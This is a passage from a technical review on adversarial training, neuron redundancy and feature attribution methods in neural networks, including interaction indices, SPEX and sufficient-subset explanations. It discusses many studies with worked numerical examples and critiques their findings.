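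Adversarially trained networks needed even fewer neurons on all the tasks. In a robust ResNet50, a random 10% of the neurons were more than 90% similar to the whole layer, as measured by comparing which images each represents as alike. The effect was generally stronger when training limited the overall size of the changes to an image rather than the largest change to any one pixel.

Dropout, which rewards duplication more directly, had almost no effect on diffused redundancy at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. This is surprising because it greatly reduced vulnerability in the small networks of Gutknecht and colleagues. But their layers had only five neurons, while a layer with 2,048 probably has few indispensable neurons even without dropout. Width had a clear effect. When Nanda and colleagues tested a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in the layer, it needed at least about 90% of them.

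DR can be high even when no neuron duplicates another. Suppose a layer contains only two features, a and b, and each of its 100 neurons is a different weighted sum of them. Any two neurons are then enough to recover both features, so a task that uses them needs only 2% of the layer. A high DR shows that the task needs far fewer directions than the layer has neurons, but not how the features are arranged among the neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that random subsets of more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did about as well as the same number of principal components, which fits this interpretation.

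### Near-duplicate channels

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* looks for the copies themselves. A channel of an image network produces a feature map, a grid of values that gives the channel's activity at each position. The researchers compared the active maps for each image by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A map counted as redundant if it belonged to a group linked by similarities above 0.95. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks given stronger adversarial training tended to have more redundant maps. The average similarity between maps also rose, so the result does not depend on the 0.95 threshold. The increase was larger in networks with more capacity.

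The researchers were looking for redundancy because engineers use it to protect signals from noise, as in error-correcting codes. But exact copies do not protect against an altered input. The researchers also suggested that coupled maps help limit how strongly the network responds to a change, which is more plausible but untested.

Their measure may also overstate the number of duplicates. It does not subtract each map's average before comparing maps, so two maps can be similar merely because both are active everywhere. Suppose two maps have an average of 5 and vary around it independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their cosine is about 25/26 = 0.96, which is high enough to count as redundant. The same study found that robust networks have more maps that are active almost everywhere for every image, so some of the extra duplicates could be maps of this kind. Comparing the maps after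 subtracting their averages would show how many duplicates remain.

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) found that layers far apart have more similar representations in a robust network than in an ordinary one. They describe this as a lack of specialisation. The similarity suggests that the later layers of robust networks transform the representation less, but not that any layer contains several copies of a feature. For example, a layer that passes on its input unchanged has the same representation as the layer before it, even if each of its channels is unique.

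### Difficult tasks and narrow networks

The conflict isn't only between different measures. Even studies that count features disagree on whether adversarial training reduces the number. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted them with sparse autoencoders. They let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, and define the number of effective features as

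F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features each supply a quarter of the activation, F is 4. If one supplies 97% and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. Duplicate channels hardly affect this measure, because a single autoencoder feature can represent three channels that always have the same activity.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features for tasks with two classes, sometimes doubling it, but tended to reduce the number for tasks with ten classes, by up to 60%. The effect also depended on width. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes.

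They conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity but reduces the number of features in a network without it. This would explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only reductions. Their toy networks had five times as many features as dimensions, and ImageNet's thousand classes would also leave little spare capacity.

Adversarial training can reduce the number of effective features in some layers of a network and increase it in others. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the late layers no longer gained features.

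The pattern has exceptions. For some tasks, mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it, and some simple networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The count also depends on the autoencoder. Near-duplicates like those Zhang and Wang found would raise the count without any change in the network, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count only for comparisons under identical settings. Still, the finding is strong enough to show that robust networks don't always represent fewer features.

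### Simple representations and small circuits

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image networks and toy models, but *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests a language model. Elimadi, who also wrote *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, continued training copies of GPT-2 small on a billion words and word fragments, one normally and several adversarially. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent the words, not the words themselves. Both the ordinary model and the most robust one still chose the right name in more than 99% of sentences like the one about Mary and John.

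The robust model's representations were simpler by two measures. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activity with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 of the autoencoder's features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary model.

Elimadi then looked for circuits, meaning sets of connections between components that are enough to produce the behaviour. The model has 32,491 such connections. He ranked them by their estimated effect, kept the top k, and gave all the others the values they would have if the names were swapped. The faithfulness of the circuit is

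F(k) = (circuit's score − swapped score) / (normal score − swapped score)

If the normal score is 3 and the swapped score is −3, a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6 = 90%. He tested a limited list of circuit sizes and recorded the smallest that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
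| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Simpler representations therefore came with smaller circuits only at high levels of faithfulness. The other robust models and a pair trained on different text showed the same difference at 90% and 95% faithfulness. In the ordinary model, the last part of the behaviour seems to depend on thousands of connections with small effects. That resembles a classifier that relies on many weak inputs, although connections can also have small effects because they can substitute for one another.

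Circuit size doesn't show which of these is the case. If a network has three identical routes, each enough on its own, a small circuit containing just one can reproduce the behaviour, and the search may never find the other two. The ranking also relies on gradients, which can be misleading when components can replace one another. The two models performed equally well only on this task. On a second task, comparing years, adversarial training had weakened the behaviour itself.

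### Fewer features, each on more units

These findings could be reconciled if adversarial training leaves a network with fewer distinct features, each repeated across more units. A layer with twelve channels can illustrate what this explanation predicts and what else could produce the same results.

| Arrangement of the layer | Distinct features | Channels with a duplicate | Channels that guarantee access to every feature |
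|---|---|---|---|
| twelve features, one per channel | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| four features, each copied to three channels | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| four features, mixed differently in each channel | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last column is the number of randomly chosen channels that is always enough. With copies, nine channels could still miss all three that carry a given feature. With mixtures, any four channels are enough, as long as no mixture is a weighted sum of three others.

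Moving from twelve features to four, in either arrangement, would lower the number of effective features and the error of a sparse autoencoder, and would let smaller random subsets of units replace the whole layer. The findings from Gorton and Lewis and from Nanda and colleagues therefore support fewer features spread over more units, but not repetition in particular. Only the count of near-duplicate maps distinguishes copies from mixtures, and it also includes maps that merely share a high level of activity.

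The distinction matters when attributing an output to units, because ablating a copy weakens only one feature, while ablating a channel that mixes features disturbs several of them.

"Fewer features" is safer as a description of what the original classifier relies on than of what the hidden layers contain, because retraining the last layer brings non-robust features back into use. In the late layers of a wide ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bereska and colleagues found a larger number of effective features after adversarial training. The study of feature maps found more near-duplicates in networks of the same design trained on the same pictures. If both measurements are right, adversarial training may increase both the number of features and the number of copies in the same network. But the two groups trained their networks separately, so this is only a possibility.

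Dropout directly rewards a network for repeating features across neurons. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to 50% in small networks, and most sharply in narrow ones. They suggest that each feature then occupies several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. A network could therefore have fewer features and more redundancy, as may also happen under adversarial training, but they did not count the neurons per feature in either case.

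A proper test would count features and copies in the same layer, before and after adversarial training. For each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds, the number of channels it is spread over is roughly

(Σⱼ dⱼ²)² / Σⱼ dⱼ⁴

where dⱼ is the entry for channel j in the feature's decoder direction. This equals 1 if the feature uses one channel and 3 if it uses three equally. Comparing the channels after subtracting their averages would then show whether they are copies or different mixtures.

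Researchers would also have to remove units, because channels with similar activity can have very different effects on the output. If a robust network relies on copies, ablating a whole group should do much more damage than the single ablations combined. Elimadi checked something related by including backup components in his circuits, but the circuits contained only 10 to 14 components and reproduced little of the behaviour.

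## Attributions in adversarially trained networks

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training reduces redundancy inside a network. But it does change the function that the network computes, and attributions to the inputs depend only on that function. Heat maps of adversarially trained networks often look cleaner, with most of the heat on the object, but they may not be more accurate.

An attribution map is tidy if most of the attribution falls on a few inputs where a person would expect it, and accurate if its numbers predict how this particular network's output would change when the inputs change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls accuracy faithfulness and gives two conditions for it. The attributions must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the network must have been trained on inputs with such changes. Adversarial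 training exposes a network to small alterations, so it helps meet the second condition for those, but not for larger changes such as masking an object.

### Why the maps become sparser

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues gave an early explanation in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They analyse one-layer networks, F(x) = A(w · x), where A is a fixed function such as the logistic curve. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. The most damaging alteration moves every input by the full ε, in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, and the error becomes

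g(ε Σ|wᵢ| − y w · x)

where g is an increasing function and y is the correct answer, 1 or −1. The attack therefore acts like a penalty on the total size of the weights.

Let aᵢ be the average of xᵢy, which measures how strongly input i goes with the answer. In one training step, the size of a nonzero weight changes on average by at most

ḡ × (aᵢ sign(wᵢ) − ε)

where ḡ is a positive number that is the same for all the weights. A weight therefore shrinks on average if ε is larger than the strength of its input. In the example with one strong input and a hundred weak ones, the strengths are 0.9 and 0.3. With ε = 0.6, the bracket is −0.3 for a weak input with a positive weight, so its weight shrinks. It is 0.3 for the strong input, so its weight can grow.

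For a one-layer network, integrated gradients have an exact formula:

IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

An input with a weight of zero gets no credit, so sparse weights give sparse attributions. The adversarially trained network's map is sparser than the ordinary network's because adversarial training changed which inputs the network uses. Both maps are accurate, since the ordinary network did use the weak inputs.

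The derivation assumes that the inputs are independent within each class. This excludes copied inputs and suppressors, the two cases where attributions are hardest to interpret.

Chalasani and colleagues measured sparseness with the Gini index, which is 0 if every input has the same attribution and close to 1 if a single input has all the attribution. They compared adversarial training with the lasso penalty on weights.

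| Data | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost (points) | Gini gain, lasso | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| pictures of clothing | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| mushrooms | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| spam emails | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

In the one-layer models for mushrooms and spam, the lasso made attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training did, as expected from the formula. It hardly helped in the image models, which had several layers. Sparse weights do not guarantee sparse attributions in a deep network, so the gain from adversarial training there needs another explanation.

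Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, provide one for networks with two layers. If a function is nearly linear around an input, the worst alteration changes its output by about

ε × Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

so adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute slopes. For two gradients of the same length, this sum is lower for the more concentrated one. It is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71). Lunk and colleagues consider what happens as the data and the number of neurons grow without limit while the attack and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. They prove that a subsequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable error. Among such classifiers, it has the smallest combination of average absolute slopes and complexity.

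The objective they analyse is identical to adversarial training only for certain measures of error, and real attacks are not vanishingly small. The theorem is also about which function training selects, so it could explain why a robust network's gradient is sparse, but it is not evidence that an ordinary network's gradient is wrong.

### The empty-block test

To test whether gradients highlight the right pixels, researchers need images in which they already know which pixels those are. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built such images in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by stacking two blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other showed the same square pattern in every image, so it carried no information about the class. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

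Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the empty block changed almost none of their classifications, so ablation would attribute almost nothing to that block. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. In Miklautz and colleagues' two-digit test, by contrast, an attack on the irrelevant half changed an ordinary network's classifications.

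Shah and colleagues' explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To check this, they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and not the empty block.

They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five equals the answer, 1 or −1, and the other nine are 0. Their theorem shows that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients on all of the first five inputs. Ordinary networks they trained on these data behaved this way. In robust networks, trained against changes of up to 0.35 per input, the gradients highlighted only the input that held the answer.

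They leave open how adversarial training prevents leakage in general, but two simple functions suggest a mechanism. One adds up the first five inputs. The other also adds them up, but first moves each input 0.35 closer to zero, so that values between −0.35 and 0.35 count as 0. If the third input is 1 and the others are 0, the two functions compare as follows:

| | Plain sum | Sum with threshold |
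|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.65 |
| Gradient, first five inputs | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Output after an attack lowers all five by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.30 |

The attack defeats the plain sum by lowering the four inputs that contain nothing. A network can resist the attack by ignoring small values, which also removes those inputs from its gradient.

Both gradients are correct. Raising the first input slightly would increase the plain sum, although that input contributes nothing to the current output. With a baseline of zero, ablation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give all the credit to the third input for both functions. In this example, adversarial training makes the gradient a better guide to contributions but does not improve the methods that already measured them.

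For ordinary photographs, Shah and colleagues ranked each image's pixels by gradient, kept only a fraction from the top or bottom of the ranking, and trained new networks on those pixels. When the rankings came from ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, and less than 40% of the pixels were kept, the new networks predicted the class better from the lowest-ranked pixels than from the highest-ranked ones. When the rankings came from robust networks, the new networks did better with the highest-ranked pixels, and the gap grew with the strength of the adversarial training.

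This test measures how much information about the class the selected pixels give a new network, not how much the original network used them. The positions of the remaining pixels may also reveal an object's outline. A map that traces objects neatly could therefore score well even if it described the original network badly.

### Foreground and background

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared many more combinations of training and attribution methods. They trained networks of three designs in four ways. Two were ordinary training, with either stochastic gradient descent or Adam. The other two were adversarial training, with alterations found either in a single step by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or in several smaller steps by projected gradient descent (PGD).

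The images came from CIFAR-10 and two sets of larger pictures, STL-10 and RIVAL-10, each with ten classes. For every network, they computed maps with six methods:

- saliency, the absolute value of the gradient
- gradient × input
- integrated gradients
- guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the layers
- Grad-CAM
- guided Grad-CAM, which combines the previous two

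Networks trained with FGSM and PGD ranked the pixels of the same image more similarly than the two ordinarily trained networks did. Robust and ordinary networks agreed only weakly with each other. Robust networks of different designs also produced strongly correlated maps. Integrated gradients for the hidden layers showed the same difference in the early layers, but by the last block, ordinary networks agreed with each other about as closely as robust ones did.

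Santos and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on linear classifiers, whose robustness at an image x is |x · w| / ‖w‖, where w is the list of weights and also the gradient. They argue that two equally robust classifiers should have similar gradients. This follows only if their robustness matches at every possible image, which is close to assuming that the classifiers are the same. At the single image x = (1, 1), for example, classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally robust, but their gradients are nonzero at different pixels.

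Agreement between attribution maps is also weak evidence that they are accurate. Two robust networks may produce similar maps because they rely on the same pixels, or because their gradients both resemble the input image.

To find out where the attribution falls, Santos and colleagues outlined the objects in 1,200 STL-10 images by hand. They chose 40 images per class at each of three confidence levels: below 50%, from 50% to 90%, and above 90%. They then divided the average attribution inside the outline by the average outside it. This ratio was higher for the PGD networks than for the Adam networks with every attribution method except guided backpropagation, mostly because the background received less attribution. For saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the ratio in robust networks also rose significantly with confidence.

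The exception is not surprising. Shah and colleagues cite earlier tests in which guided backpropagation produced much the same map after researchers randomised the network, so a change in training may barely affect it either. Santos and colleagues also treat a rising ratio as a sign that an attribution method is reliable. This assumes that a confident network uses the object, but an accurate map should help to show whether it does.

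### When the background changes

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had tested this without relying on heat maps. They created RIVAL-10, whose images come with outlines of the objects, and added random noise either to the object or to the background. If a_fg is a network's accuracy with a noisy object, a_bg its accuracy with a noisy background, and ā the average of the two, then its relative foreground sensitivity is

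RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

With accuracies of 60% for noisy objects and 80% for noisy backgrounds, this is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.33. A positive value means that noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise on the background. The researchers tested each network with about 350,000 noisy images per region, at seven levels of noise.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group, far below those of ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues turned the background grey. Yet Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects about equally well for all kinds of network, so they did not reveal the difference.

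Santos and colleagues object that Moayeri and colleagues report no uncertainty for their main comparison and seem to have tried fewer settings for robust ResNets. The first objection is fair, since testing on thousands of images cannot make up for having few networks. The second is weaker, because Moayeri and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training and found that it made little difference. Robust networks were also more sensitive to surroundings in the coloured-border tests in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*. Santos and colleagues could have compared the two measures more directly using the outlines in RIVAL-10, but they measured their ratio only on STL-10.

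The two studies also used different networks. Santos and colleagues trained theirs directly on the ten classes, while Moayeri and colleagues gave networks trained on ImageNet a new last layer. That layer can use patterns that the original one ignored, which may have made the robust networks look more dependent on backgrounds than they were.

Both results could still be right, because a gradient describes small changes and the noise was often large. In the example with the threshold, lowering the first input from 0 to −1.5 changes the output from 0.65 to −0.5. The plain sum also falls to −0.5. The two functions are then equally wrong, but only the plain sum's gradient includes the first input. The tidier map is accurate for changes of up to 0.35 and misleading about larger ones.

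### Training a network to have better maps

If robust networks have clearer gradients, training a network to have clear gradients might make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, added two terms to the ordinary training loss. One rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as a target map, and the other penalises large gradients. They made their best target maps by averaging a robust network's gradients over 50 noisy versions of each image and setting small values to zero.

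| Training or source of target maps | Digits under attack | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| penalty on gradient size only | 60.6% | 32.3% |
| maps from a robust network | 66.9% | 46.6% |
| the same maps with the pixels shuffled | 54.4% | 29.2% |
| maps from an ordinary network | 56.0% | 28.0% |
| adversarial training | 73.0% | 59.4% |

Most of the gain on digits came from smaller gradients, since even shuffled maps helped a great deal. But the content of the maps also mattered. Robustness fell steadily as Noack and colleagues shuffled more of the pixels, even though the gradients became smaller.

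The useful maps came from a network that was already robust and may have passed on what it had learned, so the experiment does not show that clear maps cause robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that averaged gradients usually worked better than single ones from the same network, and that people find averaged gradients clearer. But an average over 50 noisy images also contains more information about how the robust network behaves around each image. Maps from an ordinary network, averaged in the same way, did about as well as shuffled maps.

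### Newer tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the early results look less general. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) repeated the comparison on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training raised the Gini index of the gradient from 0.54 to 0.74 on clothing and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. The ImageNette network was only 12.2% accurate under attack, so it may not have been robust enough to show a larger effect.

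The robust networks' maps were more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, but less stable on a measure that compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores. This happened on all three datasets, for both gradients and integrated gradients. Part of the lower stability may come from the measure, because a robust network's scores change less, so the same change in the map counts for more.

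Adding a layer that blurs the network's early feature maps reduced the problem. In a survey, 65 people found the resulting attribution maps more trustworthy and more sufficient as explanations. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, which depends at least as much on its tidiness as on its accuracy.

Adversarial training does not always make attribution maps tidier. In tests on images for vehicles, *Smaller is Better* (2025) found that it made maps noisier and less sparse than ordinary training, with every attribution method tested. Pruned networks, which had some of their weights removed, had the sparsest maps. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that the benefit may also be specific to images, where robust patterns tend to be visible to people. In other kinds of data, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

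There is less evidence on transformers. Santos and colleagues expected their approach to extend to vision transformers but did not test any. A reproduction study, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), supports the claim that denoising and smoothing can stabilise vision transformers' explanations under attack, but this is a different method from adversarial training.

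For language models, the evidence is indirect. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small adversarially but studied circuits instead of attributions to words. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes adversarial training of a sparse autoencoder attached to GPT-2, which was itself left unchanged. Of the 20 most active features for an input, the researchers could identify only two or three that would provably stay in the top 20 under attack, though more may stay in practice. They attribute the low number to GPT-2's own lack of robustness, which suggests that making only the explanatory tool robust is not enough.

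### Whose output the map explains

A robust network's attribution map does not explain the decisions of the ordinary network it replaces, because the two are different networks. Suppose a hospital uses an ordinary network to read scans but shows doctors the cleaner map from a robust one. If the ordinary network relies on a faint texture that the robust one ignores, doctors will not see that reliance in the map.

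The hospital could also use the robust network for the diagnoses, so that the map describes the network that makes them, but the diagnoses might be worse. On STL-10, one design that Santos and colleagues tested was 86.4% accurate when trained with Adam and 72.1% accurate with PGD training. Another fell from 85.7% to 80.3%. The loss of accuracy depends on the task, since robust and ordinary networks did equally well in the empty-block test. Equally accurate networks can still have different maps. For example, the plain sum and the sum with a threshold both classify every unaltered example correctly, but their gradients differ.

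Adversarial training also leaves part of the ambiguity that redundant data cause, though it can settle how credit is divided between two inputs that carry the same information at different strengths. If x₂ is always a tenth of x₁, a weight of 10 on x₂ gives the same output as a weight of 1 on x₁. An attacker who can change either input by ε can then change the output ten times as much through x₂, so adversarial training favours x₁. Such preferences may be one reason why the attribution maps of robust networks agree with one another.

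Exact copies are equally robust, so this reason to prefer one of them disappears. The models f_c = (1 + c)x₁ − c·x₂, which no test on real data can distinguish, respond differently to attacks that change the two inputs separately:

| c | Shares of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) | Largest change if each input can move by ε | Largest change if the whole alteration has length ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6, −5 | 11ε | 7.8ε |
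| 0 | 1, 0 | ε | ε |
| −½ | ½, ½ | ε | 0.71ε |
| −1 | 0, 1 | ε | ε |

Either kind of adversarial training would discourage the extreme shares of 6 and −5, which is an improvement. But if the attack limits the change to each input separately, every c from −1 to 0 is equally robust, and other details of training determine whether x₁ gets all the credit, half of it or none. Limiting the overall length of the change instead favours equal shares, as does adding weight decay in the linear case that Lunk and colleagues describe. The equal split then comes from the choice of attack or penalty, because nothing in the data distinguishes x₁ from x₂.

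## Attribution to groups of inputs, and its limits

If nothing in the data distinguishes x₁ from x₂, an attribution can still credit the two inputs together. In the models f_c = (1 + c)x₁ − c·x₂, the interventional shares at (1, 1) are 1 + c and −c, which sum to 1 for every c, as do the observational shares of ½ and ½. The interventional and observational values therefore agree when x₁ and x₂ are treated as a single input, and the unknown c no longer affects the result. The same is true of suppressors. In the small example, both kinds of Shapley value give the pair a total of −1, the whole output, at the input (1, 2).

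Grouping inputs hides some facts, such as what the model would do if only one of two sensors failed. It also requires someone to decide which inputs belong together. That is easy for exact copies, but in a photograph nearly every pixel is correlated with its neighbours, so groups have no natural boundaries. Another option is to identify groups from the model's behaviour.

### Interactions between inputs

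An interaction index measures how far the joint effect of several inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two inputs and a baseline x′, it is

I₁₂ = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x₂) + f(x′₁, x′₂)

For the alarm function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at (1, 1), this gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each input alone raises the output by 1, but both together raise it by only 1, which is 1 less than the sum of their separate effects. A negative index for a pair indicates this kind of redundancy.

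The Möbius coefficient extends this definition to a set T of any size:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over all subsets S of T

As before, v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The coefficients of all the non-empty sets add up to f(x) − f(x′), and the Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the members of its set.

| Function at (1, 1) | m for x₁ alone | m for x₂ alone | m for the pair | Shapley values |
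|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3, 2 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½, ½ |

The product and the alarm have the same Shapley values, but their interaction indices have opposite signs.

The sign is harder to interpret for larger sets. If any one of three detectors is enough to set off an alarm, each detector has a coefficient of 1, each pair −1 and the three together +1. The +1 corrects for the pairs, which subtract too much, and does not mean that the detectors work only in combination. The index for a pair also depends on the third detector. The index is −1 if the third detector is off and 0 if that detector is on, because the alarm then sounds whatever the other two do. The Shapley interaction index, which averages over such cases, gives −½.

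### Finding interactions among hundreds of words

A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five, so nobody can test every set on a large language model. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe a way to find the important sets without listing them all. They mask some of the words, record the model's output f(S) for the set S of words that remain, and write the output as a Fourier sum:

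f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all sets T

Each coefficient F(T) is added if an even number of T's words remain and subtracted if an odd number do. For the alarm function, F is ¾ for the empty set and −¼ for the other three sets. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction index, −1.

SPEX works only if the coefficients are sparse, meaning that all but a few are close to zero. It then proceeds as follows:

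1. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal the total of each bin. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
2. It repeats the measurements with certain words switched, so that masked words return and visible ones disappear. F(T) changes sign if T contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of sign changes over many repeats identifies T. An error-correcting code determines which words to switch, which keeps small errors from spoiling the result.
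3. It sorts the coefficients into bins in three different ways and uses the ones it has identified to untangle bins that hold several.

With 100 words and interactions of up to five words, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predict the output under new random masks. They measured this with R², the proportion of the variation in output that the prediction explains. Even for the two-input alarm function, the best additive prediction, ¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, has an R² of only ⅔ because it omits the interaction. On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, SPEX predicted the outputs up to 20% better than methods that score single inputs. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

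SPEX can also reveal redundancy. For a picture of a dog playing with a basketball, the dog and the ball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog had negative ones. Kang and colleagues take the negative interactions to mean that these parts supply overlapping evidence.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs to about a tenth by also using the fact that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. They took the sets with the largest coefficients for 20 reviews and captioned images, and deleted one member from each set. More than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

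Boosted decision trees are good at learning functions of this kind. A tree may split first on whether "never" is visible and then on whether "fails" is, so it learns the effect of the pair by building on the effect of the single word. Butler and colleagues therefore run the language model on random masks, train the trees to predict its output, and calculate the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients match the accuracy of the full set. On four datasets, the predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those from a lasso model with one weight per input. The lasso also stopped improving as the number of runs grew, because it cannot represent interactions between inputs.

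The method does less well when large interactions occur without smaller ones. The simplest case is the exclusive-or, where neither input has any effect on average, so a tree that grows one split at a time has no useful first split.

Extreme redundancy is also a problem for both methods. Suppose any one of ten sentences is enough for the right answer. The methods keep each sentence in about half of the masks, so a mask removes all ten only about once in 1,024 runs, and the output rarely changes. The function has 1,023 coefficients besides the constant, all equal to −1/1,024, so it is far from sparse. Neither method would identify any of the sentences as important, although the model cannot answer without at least one of them.

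### Listing several sufficient subsets

A list describes this example better than any set of coefficients, because each of the ten sentences is a sufficient subset. Carter and colleagues searched for one such subset per image. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for several. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's confidence on the original image, but no longer do so if any one patch is removed.

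About 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images had an explanation of at most ten patches, a fifth of the picture. With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per image when no two could share a patch, and 4.51 when two could share one.

These averages conflict with a second count in the same paper, where 79% of images had only one explanation under the stricter rule, 15% had two and 3% had three or four. The most common number is one in the second count but two in the first. The safest conclusion is that at least about a sixth of the images have several separate explanations. Either count could be too low, since the search examined only a small fraction of the possible sets.

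*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) bases a similar search on the theory of actual causality. In this theory, an input can be a cause even if removing it alone changes nothing, as long as it makes a difference after certain changes to the other inputs. Each fire detector counts as a cause because it would matter if the other were off. In tests on three networks and three datasets, the paper's tool, MultEX, found more explanations per image than competing tools.

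A list of subsets can overwhelm a reader, so Shitole and colleagues draw a graph. It starts from up to three different sufficient regions and shows how the network's confidence falls as patches are removed from each. In a test, 60 students saw two partly covered versions of an image and chose the one in which the network would be more confident. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, while the groups given two kinds of heat map averaged 5.4 and 5.3, barely better than guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports that heat maps did not help significantly compared with no explanation.

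The questions favoured the graph because they were about the network's confidence on partly covered images, which the graph displays. Another group saw only the sufficient regions and scored significantly lower than the students with the full graph, so part of the benefit came from seeing how confidence falls as patches are removed, not just from seeing several regions.

### The cost of removing inputs together

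Joint ablation is the most direct way to detect redundancy, such as that between the alarm function's inputs or between attention heads that can replace one another. But an investigator who doesn't know which inputs are redundant with each other has to try many combinations.

| Patches removed together | Combinations for an image of 49 patches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 2 | 1,176 |
| 3 | 18,424 |
| 5 | 1,906,884 |
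| 10 | about 8.2 billion |

At a thousand runs per second, testing every set of ten would take 95 days for a single image. Testing sets of individual pixels would take far longer.

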